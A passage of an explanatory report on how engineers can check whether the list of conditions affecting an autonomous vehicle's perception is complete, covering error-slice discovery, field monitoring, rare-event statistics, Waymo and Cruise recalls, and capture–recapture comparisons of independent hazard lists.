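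The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions. The students' descriptions were correct for 35% of the random samples, 49% of PlaneSpot's groups and 73% of Domino's, although only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant.

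Descriptions that fit the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Plumb and colleagues explain why with an example in which a model recognises 90% of zebras that appear with people, but the algorithm returns only the 10% that the model missed. Anyone who looks at that group will wrongly conclude that the model fails when zebras and people appear together.

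The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. They weren't specialists in the subject of the photographs, but people hardly need specialist knowledge to recognise the trains, giraffes and broccoli in them. Engineers who add an attribute because it seems obvious that a group of errors shares it should first test that guess on new images.

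Some recent work gives people a larger part in the search. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users explore groups of detection errors visually and query them in ordinary language. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have an annotator confirm whether selected errors share a pattern. In tests on toxic comments, they achieved competitive accuracy on several slices using 2–10% of the available labels. People had already defined those slices, so the study provides little evidence about naming new ones.

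### When the name is not the cause

A correct description of the errors can still mislead engineers about their cause. The detector may be missing signs in front of brick because most of them stand in the shade of narrow old streets. If the engineers add "brick" to the list and photograph a few hundred signs against sunny brick walls, they will fill the new cells, but the detector will still miss signs in the shade.

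Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, found a case like this in simulated street scenes. Their model labelled each pixel of an image, and they scored from 0 to 1 how closely its outline of each pedestrian overlapped with the true one. The model did worst on two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, 9 and 23, which on average scored 0.18 and 0.20 below the best figure.

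They then paired pedestrians of different figures that were similar in distance, size, visibility and position in the image, and measured the gap again. For figure 9 the gap disappeared, and pedestrians with that figure scored 0.03 higher than their matches. The original gap had arisen because those pedestrians appeared in harder situations. For figure 23 the gap grew to 0.24, so the figure itself was probably the problem. An engineer who looked only at the raw scores would have collected more images of both figures and largely wasted the effort on figure 9.

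Matching works only for properties that someone has recorded. If the simulator had not stored how much of each pedestrian was visible, the researchers could not have ruled out visibility as the cause. They accept that nobody can annotate every property that might influence performance. Engineers must already suspect shade to separate its effect from that of brick, so the check on a new attribute depends partly on the old list.

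Retesting the model gives some protection against naming an irrelevant group. In the Apple study, the researchers tested the hypothesis about bicycles behind people by giving matching images more weight in further training. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on all bicycle images. An improvement of that size would be surprising if the named group had nothing to do with the errors. It still doesn't establish the cause, because extra images of brick, for example, could help a detector by including more shade.

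### What an empty round shows

Analysing a model's errors cannot reveal an unlisted factor that never occurs in the test data. SMIRK's simulator has no figure of a girl, so no error analysis could have revealed a problem with detecting girls. Factors that occur only a few times are nearly as hard to find. HiBug2 discards any group of fewer than ten images. If 1% of stop signs stand in front of brick, a random sample of 1,000 signs has only a 54% chance of including at least ten of them. The Apple researchers could not reach a conclusion about cars behind trees because they had too few examples, and they say that the coverage of the evaluation data limits what their method can discover.

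Chen and colleagues try to get past this limit by predicting weak groups that are missing from the validation images. Some of the predictions were good, and classifiers' performance fell by as much as 64.6% on the predicted groups. But someone still had to obtain images of each group to test the predictions. Because there were no errors to learn from, the predictions came from recombining known attributes or from a language model.

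Engineers also need to decide when to stop collecting data and retraining. Sahu and Carlan would stop collecting data for a measure once it reaches a target that engineers derive from the system's safety requirements. They call a test set "adequate" if it exposes defects from every *identified* safety-critical class, and they leave unknown classes to monitors that run while the system is in use. This division of work is reasonable, but it makes adequacy relative to a list of defects. Ryan and McDermid's approach implies that engineers should instead stop retraining when the remaining gaps are tolerable or the rest of the system can handle them, but engineers can judge this only for gaps they have found.

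A third rule is to stop after several rounds that produce no new attribute. The strength of this evidence depends on the chance that a round would have exposed a missing factor. Domino found 38% of the planted weaknesses in photographs, and Johnson's students described 73% of Domino's groups correctly. Multiplying these rates puts the chance at about 0.28, which is only a rough guide because the studies used different models. The table applies this estimate to the earlier example, where the probability that the list omitted a serious factor was 0.30.

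| Rounds without a new attribute | If any missing factor would occur in the test data | If there is an even chance that it never occurs there |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Five, each independent | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 |

In the right-hand column, the probability never falls below 0.18, because half of the original risk comes from factors that no round can reach. To lower it further, the engineers need data from another source.

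Five independent rounds are also hard to arrange. Rerunning the same algorithm on the same images will mostly give the same answer. Once engineers have used the errors on a set of test images to decide what to collect, the retrained detector will tend to do well on those images, so they need fresh ones for each round. Plumb and colleagues also cite evidence that repairing one weakness in a model often makes others worse, so an empty round before retraining is weaker evidence about the retrained detector.

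Whether a round of error analysis finds a new attribute also depends on the settings. In most of their experiments, Gannamaneni and colleagues counted a group as weak only if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average. For one model with a very high average error, they lowered the threshold to the average. A team that wanted to finish could raise the threshold until a round found no new attributes.

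Engineers can make a more modest claim with better support. Suppose they test the final detector on 3,000 new signs, chosen at random from the roads where the car will drive, and a listed attribute accounts for every miss. They can then be about 95% confident that unexplained misses affect fewer than one sign in 1,000. This limits how often unlisted factors cause misses on those roads, but not how many such factors there are or how bad the consequences would be. It also relies on the engineers explaining each miss correctly, and almost every image has some shade, rain or clutter that a reviewer could wrongly blame.

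## Finding missing factors through operation in the field

Vehicles in service meet conditions that nobody selected, including some that error analysis before release can't reach, so developers rely on operation to expose some of the factors missing from the attribute list. A car whose detector has trouble detecting stop signs against red brick will sooner or later approach one, whether or not "background" is on the list. That encounter can improve the list only if someone notices that the detector missed the sign and keeps a recording of it.

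### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard that defines triggering conditions, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed, such as a detector missing signs in front of brick. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers improve the design or restrict the system's use, then test until they can show that the risk is acceptably low. They can only search for unknown ones, for instance with long test drives or randomised simulation. They don't have to find every one, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring after release, adding newly found hazards to the analysis.

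*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the terminology of industry standards still emphasises specifically identified hazards, although a driverless car operates in an open world. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) similarly objects that engineers usually base a hazard analysis on expert knowledge and treat it as finished, even though experts may overlook triggering conditions and new ones emerge over time.

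Adee's alternative shows how recorded data can change a list of factors. It starts with a causal model of why a lidar system fails to detect vehicles, with factors such as occlusion, reflection and weather. Statistical tests then identify scenes to examine more closely. The candidate explanations included cars loaded on a trailer and labelling errors, which are not road conditions. Adee eventually added one new triggering condition, traffic density, to the model. As in the earlier hypothetical case, a third variable could still explain the link between traffic density and missed detections.

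Under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, each safety performance indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. To test the claim that the stop-sign detector finds signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, developers could compare its detections with a map of known signs and treat a result below 95% as evidence against the claim. Brick walls could lower the measured rate even if nobody had thought of brick. The developers would learn that something was wrong, but not that brick was the cause. If they measured only the misses in rain, fog and glare, they would not detect the problem with brick at all.

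### What the recorder keeps

An automated car's sensors produce more data than a company can afford to upload and label, so a recorder typically keeps only short clips that match certain rules. If engineers write those rules from the attribute list, the search for missing factors becomes circular again. A recorder that saves clips in heavy rain, fog or near roadworks will return thousands of examples of those listed conditions, but will capture an unlisted factor, such as a brick wall, only by accident. The company may then mistake the lack of new factors in its field data for evidence that the list is complete.

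Outcome-based rules avoid part of this, because a collision or a hard stop triggers the recorder whatever caused it. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) outlines a safety argument of this type, in which the company monitors unusual situations aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar situation causes a loss.

Many dangerous errors have no obvious consequences. Suppose the car misses a stop sign in front of a brick wall and drives through an empty junction without braking. Nothing hits it, and its software has no record of a sign. To catch the error, the company needs a second source of information, such as a map that shows the sign or a human driver who stops for it.

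In silent mode, a person drives while the software runs in the background, and the company reviews cases where the two disagree. Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, includes field validation in silent mode among the ways to reduce uncertainty at design time. Disagreement is a good trigger for review because it doesn't require a list of conditions. However, the software never controls the car, so the company can't learn about situations that arise from the software's own decisions.

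A recorder can also save clips at random, which doesn't depend on the list either but misses most rare events. If the recorder keeps 1% of all driving and an unlisted factor causes 12 errors in a year, it has only an 11% chance of capturing any of them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose a fleet logs 20,000 hard-braking events. Engineers sort them by cause and find that 12 causes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event has a cause not yet in the log:

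P(new type) ≈ n₁ ÷ N = 12 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0006

Here n₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of events. To see why this works, take one event out of the log at random. Its cause will be absent from the other 19,999 events only if it is one of the 12 that appear once, and the probability of that is 12 in 20,000. If the next event comes from the same source as the ones in the log, its chance of being new is about the same. (Capture–recapture, which compares two independent searches, estimates the number of missing factors instead.)

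The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so engineers can't use a summer log to predict what will happen when it snows. It also assumes that events are independent, which can easily be false for a fleet of cars running identical software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the driverless taxi company Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes five cars that drove into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix on a single day. A cause that would have appeared once in the log then appears five times, which lowers n₁ and makes the list of known factors look more complete. Engineers can limit this effect by counting such a cluster as one event.

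The attribute list can also affect the estimate if engineers use it to sort the events. If they put all 12 unusual causes into a class called "other", no class has exactly one member and the estimate falls to zero. Causes that never lead to hard braking don't enter the log, so the estimate of 0.0006 doesn't cover them.

Even if an estimate of 0.0006 is correct, the risk may be large. It means that about 12 of the next 20,000 events will have causes nobody has seen, or 120 of the next 200,000 if the fleet grows tenfold. The estimate also treats all events alike. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 events with known causes leads to a death, but one in ten with unseen causes does, because nobody has designed for them. In the next 20,000 events, one would expect 0.2 deaths from known causes and 1.2 from unseen ones.

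Another estimate can be made without sorting into types. If collisions happen at random, on average once every m kilometres, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−d/m). This chance falls to 5% when d is about three times m. After n kilometres without a collision, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per kilometre. To show that collisions are on average at least 3.85 million km apart, it has to drive about 11.6 million km without one. A single collision along the way raises the requirement to about 18.3 million km.

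This zero-failure bound covers both listed and unlisted factors, which is an advantage over a coverage score. It still requires the test kilometres to resemble future ones, the collision rate to stay constant and the system to remain the same. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the company makes a software change that could affect safety. Learning this way is also inefficient. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that random testing in normal operation can use almost its entire budget on safe, uninformative cases.

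### The heavy tail

Repeatedly driving a car, finding a failure and fixing it works well if there are few kinds of failure. Koopman (2018), an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two examples to show how this approach could fail. In both, a car has an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and the company drives a billion test miles. The examples differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

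| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Practically all, about ten times each | 1% |
| Average distance between surprises once the company fixes every kind it saw | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Good–Turing estimate that the next surprise, before any fixes, is a new kind | Almost 0 | 0.99 |

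With 100,000 kinds, the company fixes about a thousand problems and the car is hardly any safer. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because rare events together make up a large share of the total. If an attribute list had a heavy tail, field operation would keep revealing new attributes without bringing the list noticeably closer to completeness.

The bottom row of the table follows from Koopman's figures and suggests a way to test the argument. A company that logged 1,000 surprises would see each kind about ten times in one case and almost every kind only once in the other. Outsiders could run this test if operators published these counts. Koopman offers the heavy tail as a possibility, and the 2018 slide that introduces it has a question mark in its title. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) likewise claims only that a heavy tail could prevent developers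 from reaching acceptable safety by fixing failures one at a time.

A defender of field learning can reply that many surprises are related. If the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and a fix for one member works for its whole family, the second example becomes equivalent to the first. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a possible case. His team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. Pedestrians in yellow raincoats and road workers in yellow vests look like separate problems, but more images of yellow clothing might solve both.

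So the argument depends largely on how far a fix generalises, and Koopman is pessimistic about this. He points out that a new combination of ordinary things can be an edge case, and gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but stay where it is if the person is a road worker holding the sign up. He adds that retraining sometimes fails to correct a bad behaviour even when engineers know exactly what it is.

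But his definition of an edge case makes the argument harder to test. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. On that definition, a car can never mishandle a condition that its data covered well, yet the incidents that companies have reported suggest that cars do this quite often.

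### What vehicles in service have revealed

The table sorts six cases by whether the relevant condition was missing from the attribute list, on the list with too little data, or covered but still mishandled. The companies' public reports don't include their attribute lists, so the sorting is an inference from how the companies and the investigators describe each failure.

| Case | Condition | Likely status |
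|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Unlisted |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Person under the car after a collision | Probably unlisted |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | School bus with its stop signals on | Covered and still mishandled |
| Waymo, 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Listed and detected, but mishandled |
| Waymo, 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Listed; partly thin coverage, partly mishandled |
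| Waymo, 2026 | Police officer hidden from view after giving a signal | Officers listed; the combination probably thin or missing |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The design made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. That omission is the clearest case of an unlisted factor, but the company didn't need a test fleet to discover it, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. Burton uses the crash to show that the failure was not only technical. The safety driver didn't notice the problem, the company supervised her badly, and regulators failed to settle who was accountable.

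The Cruise case involved a much less obvious condition. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall report the following month that the software had wrongly classed the impact as a side collision and followed its routine for leaving the traffic lane. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, but it is very dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher of those rates at 95% confidence.

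Waymo's school-bus recall has a different cause. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, its cars stopped or slowed for buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, some calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved off. The problem affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 citations but no collisions.

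Waymo had plainly considered school buses, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that situations involving them are too common to count as edge cases. A coverage count would have been the same before and after the August release, and adding "school bus" to an attribute list would not have helped.

The case also shows how a software change can undermine a zero-failure argument. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. If so, the previous 100 million miles would have supported a rate of less than one event in 33 million miles. The 12 citations came within seven weeks, at roughly one per 1.2 million miles, nearly 30 times that limit. However, NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely, so those 100 million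 miles may not have been free of them, as this calculation assumes.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but they continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) uses this incident to argue that such assistants have a safety role, although he also sees them as the practical way to handle rare situations that are too numerous to train on.

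Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another Austin case from 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

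The flood recall also involved a condition that the car recognised. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Waymo responded the same day by changing the ODD to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, while it was still developing a permanent fix.

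The freeway cases have mixed causes. In Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes these entries to failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better data might fix the recognition failures, but the priorities are a matter of design.

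Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the state's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy ready.

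A second recall that month concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a car followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Hand signals and occlusion are both obvious attributes, but a data set could include many examples of each and still have none in which an officer is blocked from view partway through an instruction.

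The table does not yet include a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car struck a student and caused minor injuries. NTSB has not determined the probable cause. NHTSA opened its own evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

All four Waymo cases in the table involve conditions that the company had at least partly considered, so a perfect attribute list would have prevented fewer of these incidents than the debate about completeness might suggest. The cases don't show that unlisted factors are rare, because a company can recall cars only for a defect that someone has identified.

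### Learning after exposure

Operation in the field addresses the problem of dependence better than most checks inside a company, because what a car encounters on the road doesn't depend on which factors its engineers thought of. The people who report problems can also be independent of the company. Waymo's own monitoring picked up what it later identified as the first school-bus event, on 22 September 2025, but NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about a car in Atlanta on the same day. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to Topka's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Education Week (2026) put the number at 23 in January and reported that cameras on the buses had recorded them.

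Those cameras capture vehicles that fail to stop when the arm is out. In effect, the school district had its own recorder with an outcome-based trigger that nobody at Waymo had chosen. An in-car recorder triggered only by collisions would have missed all 12 cited events.

The drawback is that children were at the roadside when Waymo learned this. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a district letter about a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove more than 12 million miles between the first known event and the day the first cars received the fix.

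A safety case also has to justify releasing the system before the field evidence exists. A developer who promises to find missing factors in operation is making a claim about how quickly the company will notice and repair them. That may be a good reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't support the premise that the list is complete at release. The school-bus and freeway recalls also suggest that developers need separate evidence that their repairs work, since similar incidents followed both.

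Staged release reduces exposure to unlisted factors. Burton recommends that developers expand the operating conditions and functions in deliberate steps, agree on a tolerable level of remaining risk, and define early warning signs to watch at each step. Suppose an unlisted factor causes one dangerous event per million kilometres, each car drives 300 km a day, and the company needs 30 days to notice the problem and fix it. In that time, a fleet of 100 cars would have about one such event, and a fleet of 3,000 would have about 27.

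However, a small fleet doesn't find missing factors in fewer kilometres. On average, either fleet drives a million kilometres before the first event, which takes 100 cars about a month and 3,000 cars about a day. With a small fleet, fewer events happen while the company reacts. This benefit is therefore greatest for factors common enough to appear early, and very small for the rare ones in Koopman's second example.

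Paoletto reports that Waymo already expands in steps, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Because Waymo separated freeways from other roads, it could withdraw from freeways while its taxis kept working elsewhere, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane events. But a stage can miss a fault, as Waymo's report on the school-bus recall shows. The faulty release dates from 20 August, and the first known event came about a week after it reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

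If 2% of the fleet had tried that software for four weeks first, those cars would have driven about 160,000 miles. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, the chance of the trial producing no citations would have been about seven in eight. Waymo could have improved the odds of finding the problem by sending the trial cars past schools at the start and end of the day, because its engineers knew school buses were a relevant condition. Engineers can't choose routes this way for a factor they haven't listed.

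## Independent review and separately drawn lists

A company can look for attributes its engineers left out before its cars encounter them on the road. It can ask a reviewer what is missing from the attribute list, or have a second team draw up its own list for the same system without seeing the first. Both approaches can reveal a missing attribute, but only a separate list lets the company estimate how many attributes are missing from both lists.

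If a reviewer reads the six attributes for the stop-sign detector and adds a seventh, the background behind the sign, the engineers learn that their list was incomplete, but not how many more attributes the reviewer overlooked. They can't tell how good the reviewer is at finding attributes, because the reviewer has already seen the list, and agreeing that rain and glare matter is much easier than thinking of them. The engineers can better judge a second team that draws up its own list without seeing the original. If that team comes up with five of the original six attributes, it is probably thorough, but if it comes up with only two, it has probably overlooked many others as well.

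### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. The hazards on the first team's list correspond to the tagged fish.

Let N be the unknown number of hazards, N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the two teams list, and N₁₂ the number on both lists. The second team has found a share N₁₂ ÷ N₁ of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding hazards that the first team missed, it has found the same share of all hazards:

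N₂ ÷ N = N₁₂ ÷ N₁, and therefore N = N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

For example, suppose the first team lists 20 hazards, the second lists 30, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found three quarters of the first team's hazards, so its 30 should be three quarters of a total of 40. Between them the teams found 35 different hazards, which leaves five that neither found. Subtracting the hazards found from the estimated total gives a general formula:

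missed by both = (N₁ − N₁₂) × (N₂ − N₁₂) ÷ N₁₂

The estimate therefore depends on the hazards that only one team found. If either team found no hazards that the other missed, the formula gives zero. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this one needs no log of events, so a company can calculate it before release.

Somebody also has to decide which entries match, and this is harder with attributes than with tagged fish. The two York lists for road signs illustrate the problem, but the same six people wrote both, so the totals here should not be taken as real estimates. The earlier list has three attributes and the later one has six. A strict matcher would accept only occlusion as common to both, giving an estimated total of 3 × 6 ÷ 1 = 18 attributes. A generous matcher would also match weather with rain and fog, and time of day with ambient light. The estimate would then be 3 × 6 ÷ 3 = 6, which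 implies that the later list is complete.

### Two contractors and one set of requirements

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the formula to a British defence project. Two companies were competing for a Ministry of Defence contract to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Each had to analyse the safety of its own design, so the ministry received two hazard lists based on the same requirements. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the competition. A different auditor compared them again at the end, without seeing the earlier result.

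Many entries were easy to match, such as "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level". The auditors had most trouble where one entry corresponded to several. For example, Contractor 2 had only "human error" where Contractor 1 listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. Some entries had no match at all. Only Contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only Contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. Caseley and colleagues point out that even simple hazards are hard to identify, although it would be easy to criticise the teams for missing such obvious ones.

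| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hazards on Contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on Contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |

The midpoint figures exclude some optional enhancements that were dropped before the competition ended. With those included, the contractors listed 46 and 40 hazards, still with 22 in common, and the estimated total was 83.6.

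On these estimates, the contractors had found 67% and 49% of all hazards at the midpoint, and 85% and 87.5% at the end. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may reflect a maturing process. But the combined number of known hazards fell from 56 at the midpoint to 46 at the end, whereas both lists would have grown towards 56 if each contractor had simply discovered what the other already knew. The number may have fallen because the contractors deleted or merged entries as their designs developed, or because the second auditor matched entries more generously than the first, and neither would mean that anyone had found more hazards.

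The estimate depends heavily on how many matches the second auditor accepts. With the 35 accepted, the estimated number missed by both is 0.9. It would have been 3.7 with 30 matches and 9.6 with 25.

The contractors also had a lot in common. They worked from the same user requirements and under the same defence standard. Both used checklists, experience from similar projects and HAZOP, a method in which a team asks how each part of a design could deviate from what was intended. Their analysts were of a similar standard, and they spent almost the same time on three related tasks (344 and 350 hours). Caseley and colleagues count these similarities as reasons for confidence. The similarities do make the comparison fairer, since neither list was longer just because its analysts had more time. But they also make capture–recapture less reliable, because each one makes it more likely that both contractors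 missed the same hazards.

Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent, unbiased searches. In their example, one team lists 30 hazards and another lists 20, all of which are among the 30, so the formula gives a total of 30. The first team may have found everything, or the second may have searched cursorily and found only the hazards that were easy to find.

They also cite a 1985 Finnish study by Suokas, which compared hazard analyses with each other and with accident reports. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards of the relevant kind that came up anywhere in the experiment, but only 71% of the hazards in accident reports. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap is only suggestive, but it's what one would expect if analysts tended to miss the same hazards. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

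Even among the 35 hazards that both contractors listed, they disagreed about the severity of 12. Seven ratings differed by one level, three by two levels and two by three levels. In those last two cases, one contractor called the hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Some of these differences had good explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials.

At the end of the competition, the ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed. The comparison was useful for that purpose whether or not the estimate of 46.9 was right.

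### Hazards that everyone finds hard

Two teams can work in complete isolation and still produce a badly misleading estimate. Suppose a system has 100 hazards. Sixty are easy, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 40 are hard, and each team has only a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 54 easy hazards and 4 hard ones, for a total of 58. Both lists include 48.6 of the easy ones and 0.4 of the hard ones, which makes 49 shared hazards. The estimated total is

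58 × 58 ÷ 49 ≈ 69

The teams have found 67 hazards between them, so by the formula about two should be missing. There are actually 33 missing, and nearly all of them are hard. The formula fails because 54 of the first team's 58 hazards were easy, so the second team found 84% of them but only 58% of the full set.

So it isn't enough for the teams to work separately. What is hard for one team must also be no harder than usual for the other. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the teams' average chances of finding a hazard, and c is the covariance between their chances from one hazard to the next, the formula gives approximately

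N × p̄₁p̄₂ ÷ (p̄₁p̄₂ + c)

The estimate is too low when both teams find the same hazards easy to spot (c is positive), and too high when each team is good at spotting the hazards the other tends to miss (c is negative).

| Pair of teams | Hazards found | Missed by both | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good at the same hazards | 67 | 33 | 2 |
| Each with a 58% chance of finding any hazard | 82 | 18 | 18 |
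| Good at different hazards | 91 | 9 | 180 |

In the bottom row, the second team has a 10% chance of finding each of the 60 hazards that the first team finds easy, and a 90% chance of finding each of the other 40. This pair finds the most hazards but also gets the highest estimate, so a manager who chose the pair with the lowest estimate would choose the worst one.

For teams with similar training, c is probably positive, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a lower limit. A third team can test the estimate. In the example, the formula gave about two hazards missed by both teams, but a third team with the same strengths would find about four that neither had listed.

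Software research provides evidence that people who work apart make the same mistakes. Some critical systems run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

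Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. Coding errors differ from omissions in a hazard list, but one of the shared faults was an omission. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer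 had several faults in common with others.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In the ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven teams of hazard analysts from six European countries analysed the same ammonia storage site. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams had the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions.

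The analysts were free to choose their methods, which *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) sorts into three groups. In the first, analysts start from an accident and work back to combinations of causes. In the second, they start from a deviation or a failed device and check whether it could lead to an accident. In the third, they divide the site into areas and go through standard checklists.

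The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. This is better evidence for completeness than agreement between two similar contractors, because the teams used different methods. However, the organisers had only the teams' analyses to go on, so an event that all seven missed could not have counted as important. The detailed comparison is also unpublished, so outsiders can't count how many hazards each pair of teams shared.

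In a footnote, Lauridsen and colleagues limit this agreement to the scenarios that matter for calculating overall risk. They say it would be misleading to extend it to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and preventive measures. The ways an ammonia store can cause a disaster are fairly well known, since most involve a tank, pipe or loading arm that breaks and releases gas. An attribute list is closer to the prevention problem, because developers already know that a detector can miss a stop sign and need the list to include whatever causes the miss.

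The teams also disagreed on how likely the scenarios were, even when they agreed on the scenarios themselves. For a break between a tanker truck and its unloading arm, the highest estimated frequency was about 14,000 times the lowest. The teams that calculated frequencies did largely agree on which scenarios were the most and least likely.

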